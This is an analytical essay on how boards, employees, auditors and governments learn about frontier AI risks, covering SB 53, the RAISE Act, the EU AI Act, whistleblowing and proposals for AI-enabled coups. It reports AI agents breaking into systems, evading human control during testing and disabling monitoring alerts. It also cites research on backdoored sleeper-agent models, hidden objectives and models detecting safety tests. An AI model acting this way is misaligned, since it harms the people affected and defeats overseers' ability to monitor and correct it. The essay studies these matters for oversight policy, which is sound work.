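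The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account is compatible with most of this, since her complaint was that directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see which of her examples the lawyers confirmed.

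Altman rejoined the board with three new outside directors, and OpenAI added a whistleblower hotline and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest. It also created a safety committee, on which Altman sat at first. In September 2024 the committee became independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to delay a release. It kept this power when OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025. But the committee still depends on company staff for test results, so it needs either to be able to check their reports or to be willing to refuse approval until they prove their case.

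### What employees may say

Employees could tell outsiders much that the board does not hear, but they may have signed agreements not to. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

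The ban on mentioning the agreement was important because outsiders who did not know about the agreement could have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had few complaints.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

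In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial private information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They accepted that companies had to protect trade secrets. A company could reasonably object that an employee sees only part of the evidence and may mistake a temporary problem on one team for a dangerous policy. That risk would be a reason to let employees share what they know with each other.

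Companies can also keep projects secret from most of their own employees. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, and that only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees knew about it. Staff protested, and Google later abandoned the project. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put some projects inside "information tents". Employees working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing it in the office. OpenAI was rightly worried about foreign spies, but this secrecy also keeps employees who might object to a project from learning about it.

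### Before anyone outside can use the model

Outsiders know least about a model during internal deployment, when it has no customers to report odd behaviour. If only approved staff are allowed to know about the project, most employees know little more than the public.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, guesses that a leading AI capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced. He expects company leaders to wait longer as systems improve. Some of the most serious risks can arise during this period. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists theft of the model's weights, misuse by its developers, and a model escaping human control before training is complete.

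### Could a few insiders seize power?

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that people with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to take control of a country. Their argument depends on several premises about systems that do not exist yet.

The paper starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power normally needs help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. A sceptic could object that somebody still has to hold buildings and arrest opponents, and that AI is much further from replacing soldiers than from replacing programmers. The paper suggests that plotters could begin with hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design, and gain control of physical force later.

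One project must also get far ahead of the rest, which could happen if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and its systems then make its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the company will have made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. But research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so ten times the labour may produce much less than ten times the progress. Several developers are close together today, and a rival might steal the leader's model or make the same discovery a few weeks later.

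The project's leaders must then be able to use the system for their own purposes. A chief executive might get a version without the usual safeguards and assign it a large share of the company's computers. At present, engineers would probably notice and somebody would complain. This protection weakens if AI takes over the engineers' jobs, or if only a few people are allowed to read the records of what the system has done.

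Perhaps the most doubtful premise is that nobody stops the plotters in time. In an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar acknowledged that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including many politicians, business leaders and employees of rival AI companies. They would have strong reasons to resist together. Hadshar responded that events could move faster than courts and legislatures, that a war or mass unemployment could distract people, and that enormous profits could buy some of them off. She also thought people might not notice, because companies reveal little about what their systems can do, how they allocate computing power or what deals they make with officials. The objection that people would resist seems strong, but much less so if the plot is hidden.

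Finally, the AI must do what the plotters want. A commenter on a forum post of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who lets AI seize power for them makes it easy for the AI to keep it. That risk might deter a careful plotter but might not deter a reckless one, and the public would be no better off if the AI kept the power.

A related danger is that developers could give a model secret loyalties that emerge only after a government starts using it. There is some experimental evidence for this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Hiding one crude trigger is much easier than hiding a plan to help a particular person take over a country, so the experiment supports only a small part of the argument.

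Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several institutions and audit those systems for hidden loyalties. These measures would also help against ordinary misuse, so a government could adopt them without believing that a coup is likely.

### The dispute over secret training

Kokotajlo's essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks that by default a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether an AGI was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Both groups would be in a hurry and would avoid consulting outside experts because any of them might leak.

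Kokotajlo expects even executives with bad intentions to tell the president about the project early. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew and approved would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that does not share its makers' goals, although they believe it does. If it did share them, this small group would have unprecedented power.

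He used to believe that openness was dangerous because announcing progress would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He gives three reasons for changing his mind. Rivals now seem to be racing about as hard as they can anyway, and China will probably learn about a secret American project through spying. He had also treated publishing a model's weights as the only alternative to secrecy. And he had not taken the danger of concentrated power seriously enough, because he assumed it would be enough for good people to build advanced AI first.

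His historical example is the Manhattan Project, which he says stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is broadly right, although seven congressional leaders knew the project's general purpose. His percentages for how AI might turn out are guesses. They add up to 95 and include two categories he does not define.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do once those systems reach agreed test scores. Companies would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that the system is not endangering the public, and let employees criticize that argument without needing permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers could use the internal models under close monitoring.

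One argument for tight secrecy is that it reduces the risk of theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Each additional person with access adds some risk. If each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent in a group of 50 and about 63 percent in a group of 1,000. With ten thousand outside researchers, a leak would be almost certain. Kokotajlo would let these researchers use the model without giving them a copy of the weights, so they could reveal what it can do but could not easily hand over the model itself.

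Supporters of secrecy can also argue that merely announcing a success helps rivals, because it shows them which approach works. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and concealed the model's detailed reasoning, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The announcement may have helped DeepSeek, and keeping the details secret does not seem to have gained OpenAI much time.

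Another objection, from a reader of Kokotajlo's essay, is that telling the president about the system will shift power to the president, while telling the public will not give ordinary people real control because there is no reliable way to combine everyone's wishes. This is a fair criticism of any hope that disclosure will make AI democratic, but it does not affect Kokotajlo's more modest claim that thousands of critics would find mistakes that a few dozen insiders miss. That claim seems sound for technical flaws, though less so for a dispute about who should control the system.

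### A centralized state project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. If the government took over development, officials would have to decide who could work on it. The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens. But according to the research group MacroPolo, in 2022 more top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China than in the United States. A strict rule would exclude many of the people best able to find mistakes, but including them would increase the risk of spying.

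Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes rules for "information escalation", which means getting bad news from technical staff to the people in charge. Staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

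The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. Sending them to several groups would make it harder for one manager to hide a result. Staff would have to report an ability at a level well below the one at which work had to stop, so that leaders had time to act.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other leaders. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could forward it to its final recipients. An AI version would need a rule to prevent whoever forwards messages from holding back those that embarrassed the project. Staff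 could also use a dissent channel, with a representative speaking for them so that they stayed anonymous. The project would have to resolve their complaints rather than just record them.

These rules would give the project's leaders better information, but they would help Congress less and would not directly inform the public. Hadshar doubts that a single Manhattan-style project is a good idea. She prefers something like Intelsat, the international satellite organization, with a governing body that hires several competing developers. That body could compare the developers' claims, as rival military services did with missile estimates.

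Governments can also become closely involved in AI companies without taking them over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets companies voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model 30 days before release and provides for classified tests. It also describes a dispute in which the government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said officials gave it no evidence or specifics. The government had, or claimed to have, privileged information that the model's developer could not check.

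### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the force is an advisory group that does not build it. According to KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. Its charter also includes a review of how companies and agencies report breaches.

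Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He will therefore depend on others for technical judgment. He had already rejected a pause in development, so warnings that support one may be less likely to reach the president through him.

In mid-October Clayton said the task force was considering whether to make developers report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He wanted talks with companies to be candid enough that "each step we make, the government is informed".

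The force's approach had apparently softened by its meeting on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that members discussed national standards for reporting and ways for banks, energy companies and similar firms to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It adds that AI companies had disclosed some of their incidents only after independent researchers found them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* says that an unnamed official told Bloomberg the force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for 12 months. A month earlier, the force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report.

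The softer approach could produce more information. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in legal claims, while hiding it would cost $100 million if somebody found out. The company gains from reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If limited liability cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million, that threshold falls to 5 percent. But limited liability also gives companies less reason to prevent incidents.

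MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that on 23 November the White House said Clayton would also serve as acting national cyber director until the Senate confirmed a permanent one. He now oversees secret intelligence about foreign AI, the design of the system for reporting American incidents, and cyber policy, so he can notice connections that separate offices would miss. The president also has fewer people to ask if he wants to check what Clayton tells him. Nothing public suggests that Clayton has withheld anything, and the heads of other agencies still have their own access to the companies and to Trump.

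### When an AI system writes the briefing

A president or minister may eventually get much of this information from an AI system that reads thousands of reports and summarizes them. The system would choose which facts and options the official sees, as a human adviser does. Its developer or the office that gives it instructions could influence that choice.

There is good evidence that AI tools can shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write on whether social media was good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their texts and their later survey answers moved towards that side. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst.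 People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with the least tended to distrust it. Neither experiment tested senior officials, who have staff and usually more time.

Hadshar's larger claim is a conjecture that events and information will move so fast that judges, journalists and officials will have to let AI decide what deserves their attention, and that biased systems could then hide a concentration of power. She accepts that people might refuse to use obviously bad systems, so the danger would come from a bias too slight to notice. She would give legislators, courts and investigative journalists their own access to the best AI, so that the executive branch did not have the only capable tools.

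An official might also ask specialists to check the system for bias, but the result could depend on how much the developer lets them see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Ordinary customers have the same access as the fourth team, and a government that buys its briefing system from a company may have no more unless the contract provides for it.

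## Disclosure laws, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

A government that buys an AI system can demand access to it in the contract. To learn about other systems, it needs a law, the developer's consent or an employee willing to talk. By December 2026 governments in the United States and Europe were relying on all three.

| Arrangement | What moves, and to whom | Who checks it | If the developer refuses | Status in December 2026 |
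|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks, to a state office; safety plans, to the public | The office reads the incident reports but gets no power to inspect | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports and internal risk assessments, to the state's financial regulator | A new office there | Civil fines | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
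| EU AI Act | Documents and access to models, to the European Commission | Commission staff or experts they appoint | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers in force since August 2026 |
| California's auditor laws | Evidence about models, to private auditors | The auditors, under state standards | Apparently nothing, since hiring an auditor seems to be optional | Signed; agencies are setting them up |
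| UK and US government testing | Models, often before release | Government testers | Nothing | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and records, to outsiders working in the company | The evaluators | Nothing | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | Evidence about internal controls, to auditors and board committees | The auditors | Nothing | Signed, not legally binding |
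| Whistleblower rules in SB 53 | Warnings, from safety staff to officials and managers | The attorney general, or the company itself | Employees can sue over retaliation | In force |

### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk tests when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

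Companies' summaries of their assessments give officials some view of internal deployment, but the law sets no standard for the assessments, so a company that does few of them will have little to report. The law also requires companies to follow their published plans, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if they kill or injure someone, or if they cause a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without causing harm, but only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

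The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Unless it also deceived OpenAI in the way California's SB 53 describes, the company's 29-day delay after finding the breach probably broke no deadline under that law. The July attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. SB 53 requires companies to report to California officials but not to warn the organization their model broke into, although other laws may require that.

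Legislators had considered a stronger bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists what they removed to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

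New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act follows some of California's definitions but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules, so officials can adjust some details without waiting for the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

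The EU AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of the three. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses or sends misleading answers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

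The EU act is weakest on unreleased models, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Implementation has also been slow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI, reports that only three of the 27 member states had named both required national authorities by early 2025. The delay matters less for the largest models, which the Commission supervises directly.

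State AI laws in the United States may not last. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. Twenty-four state attorneys general objected in December 2025 to a possible attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

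### When a company does not answer

California had difficulty getting answers from OpenAI in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his office's claim that the scale of the problem was unclear because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions.

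Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he says in his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

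Bonta brought the case under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. This gives some support to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which argues that general laws against fraud and harm can usually handle new technologies and that special statutes age badly. A lawsuit may also produce more information than SB 53 has, because each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. But a lawsuit starts after something has gone wrong, and one may take years.

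General law also does little to make a company look for its own failures. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53 has the same gap because its deadlines start only when a company discovers a failure.

### What disclosure costs

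Companies have good reasons, beyond protecting trade secrets, to keep some of this information from the public. A detailed incident report can show criminals which weakness an AI agent exploited before anyone has repaired it. Results from testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons can reveal which questions it answers well.

SB 53 deals with these risks by restricting who sees the information. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years, but the law does not assign anyone to check whether the redactions were necessary. Incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Only officials with "a specific need to know" may read the internal risk summaries.

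From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep a company anonymous. New York has a similar exemption, and its first annual report is due in 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Outside scientists will have no way to see the incident reports and check whether officials have read them correctly.

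The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became a second closed group under these conditions. California has one safeguard. The attorney general and the emergency office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they are not required to.

### Auditors and government testers

Officials learn from reports what a company has noticed and decided to write down, while outside testers can find things the company missed. California began preparing for outside testing in 2026 with two laws described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

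Neither seems to require developers to hire outside evaluators. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to require independent testing during training, development and release, but the legislature would have to act on them. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

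An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. New York partly avoids this problem in its own oversight. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will each pay a share of the regulator's costs, so they fund the oversight without choosing who does it. A state could also charge developers for the cost of audits and assign the auditors itself.

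Government testers depend on the developer for access, though not for money. The UK's AI Security Institute was set up in November 2023 without legislation, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. Rost adds that when a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Testers who know they could lose access may soften their criticism, and outsiders could not easily tell.

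The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It also relies on agreements with developers, and the executive order of June 2026 kept early access voluntary. Voluntary testing can still be useful. In 2025 the center found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. But a company has more reason to welcome findings like these than a finding that it should not release a model at all.

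The center needs no permission to test open-weight models. It downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published an evaluation of them in September 2025. American officials can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than the unreleased models of American companies.

Publishing refusals would be an easy improvement. If the testing bodies listed every major model and whether its developer had given them access, people could draw conclusions from a refusal. The unraveling argument works only when the audience knows that someone has something to disclose, which such a list would show.

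The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could learn more than testers who get a finished model for a few weeks. They might see training runs, internal deployment and disagreements among staff. American bank regulators similarly station examiners in large banks, but the law requires banks to open their books to the examiners. An AI company that disliked its evaluators' conclusions could end the arrangement. If the evaluators may report only to the company, their findings will inform its executives but not the government.

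The White House accord of 29 September is even less demanding. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" that commits six companies to "robust internal controls". The companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it, though breaking a commitment might embarrass a company if outsiders find out.

Few people can judge a company's safety tests, and they often move between companies, governments and research groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice. One of its writers has since joined the California emergency office that receives reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Such moves spread useful knowledge and are not evidence of misconduct, but they mean that the people who write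 the rules, apply them and work under them may soon know each other well.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

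The law also gives boards a way to hear some bad news without relying on the chief executive to pass it on, which was a problem for OpenAI's directors in 2023. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates. Developers must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses.

However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on another task may not be covered. Other California law protects that engineer for reporting illegal activity, but many dangerous practices are legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although companies often use contractors to test models. The new protections do not cover disclosures to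 journalists or to an independent safety organization, which the 2024 open letter had called for.

Whistleblowers are most valuable when a company resists other requests. When Bonta's office announced the lawsuit, it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. But an employee usually sees only one part of a project, and officials may struggle to confirm the employee's account without the company's records. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and EU rules against retaliation have protected people who report AI Act violations since August 2026.

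### Why officials may learn too late

Economic theory gives some reasons to expect these arrangements to disappoint. In a 2024 working paper, *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Steven Callander and Hongyi Li consider AI companies that know more than policymakers about possible harms. Callander (2025) summarizes the result in *Regulating AI*: a policymaker struggles to get this information because the companies hope to profit from AI, and struggles more as competition increases.

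In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rival advisers can expose each other's omissions only if their interests are opposed. Companies selling similar products may all want officials to believe that the products are safe, even though each wants the largest share of the market. A company that warned officials about a method they all used would invite rules against its own product too.

In his own chapter, Callander asks whether a policymaker who learns about a harm will still be able to act. He assumes that people learn what a technology does to society mainly by using it. That use also makes the industry larger, which gives it more money, jobs and supporters with which to block regulation. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

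Suppose officials will understand the dangers of a new kind of AI only after 100 large organizations have used it, but the industry can block new rules once 80 depend on it. Slower adoption would delay both moments without changing their order, so officials would still learn too late. A reporting law might let them understand the dangers after 60 organizations, or an agency with secure legal powers might be able to act until 120. Either change would help, which is a reason to pass disclosure laws before anyone knows what the final rules should be. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar case for building the government's capacity to gather information and test models early. They claim the burden on companies would be negligible, which is more plausible for a quarterly summary than for compulsory testing.

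California provides evidence on both sides. Lobbying weakened SB 53 in 2025, as Callander would predict. By 2026 the state depended on the industry even more. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, had helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, and Newsom proposed much stricter rules two days later. A dramatic incident can apparently restore some of a government's power, at least for a while. The legislature's response to Newsom's proposals will be a better test of that than the proposals themselves.

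Callander also hopes that governments can keep the industry politically divided, so that companies reveal private information while lobbying against each other. This is compatible with his result on competition, since companies can compete for customers and still agree about regulation. The companies' public dispute in September 2026 over a slower pace was mostly about policy and revealed little new evidence about their models.

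### Why developers support some of the laws

Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state in August 2026 to toughen it.

The favourable interpretation is that these companies know the risks better than legislators do and want rules that also bind their competitors, because a company that pays for careful testing on its own is at a disadvantage to those that do not. If this is right, a developer's support is useful evidence that the risks are serious, since a company that thought the danger was small would have little reason to ask for regulation.

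Dickinson's account of regulation suggests a less flattering explanation. He argues that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that those rules then protect established firms from new ones. Anthropic had already published a safety framework before SB 53 required one, so complying took less work than it would for a company starting from nothing. OpenAI asked for stricter state rules after its own agents had attacked another company, when new rules of some kind were probably coming. Its later call for a national law could also lead to weaker rules if Congress used that law to override state rules.

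The claim that disclosure laws protect established firms does not fit SB 53 very well, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so new companies escape them. The claim would fit a law that required expensive audits of every company. Officials learn little from a company's support for regulation in general. They would learn more if it backed provisions against its own interests, such as auditors it could not choose or fines large enough to hurt it.

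### When disclosure stops working

All these arrangements assume that somebody outside the company can understand the information. Rost argues that this gets harder as AI systems grow more capable. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is at the easy extreme. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any trained statistician could assess it, so forcing the company to publish it would solve most of the problem.

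Rost describes two problems that publication does not solve. A model may detect a safety test and behave differently during it, and he cites research in which models identified tests with up to 80 percent accuracy. An evaluator could then have the model's weights and training logs and still not know how it would behave in ordinary use. A company may also write its own safety standards, run the tests and interpret the results, leaving no independent overseer to receive the disclosure.

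He compares this with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the engineers who built the plant. Testers can show that an AI model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

Rost rated six arrangements on six criteria, including whether overseers could correct a system and whether the people it affected could challenge decisions. He found problems on one criterion for American regulation of medical AI, four for the UK institute and all six for the companies' voluntary commitments. Oversight could be getting worse as systems become more capable, or the voluntary commitments could have scored worst because they have the weakest design. Rost says that six cases cannot separate the two explanations, and he did all the ratings himself. The medical regulator's good score suggests that strong legal powers can make up for much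 of the technical difficulty.

His conclusion also applies better to tests than to records of what has already happened. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old logs, and an agent that behaves well in a test can still leave traces when it breaks into a real computer. But OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Logs would be more reliable if the company kept them on a separate system that the agents could not reach, and if someone outside the company held a copy.

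Rost points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a model works, and Newsom's recommendations would let California do this in an emergency. This power would be useful even if testing became unreliable. But an official who cannot judge the evidence might shut down a harmless model or wait too long to shut down a dangerous one. Officials would also need someone to tell them that an emergency had begun, and the first people to know would probably work for the developer.
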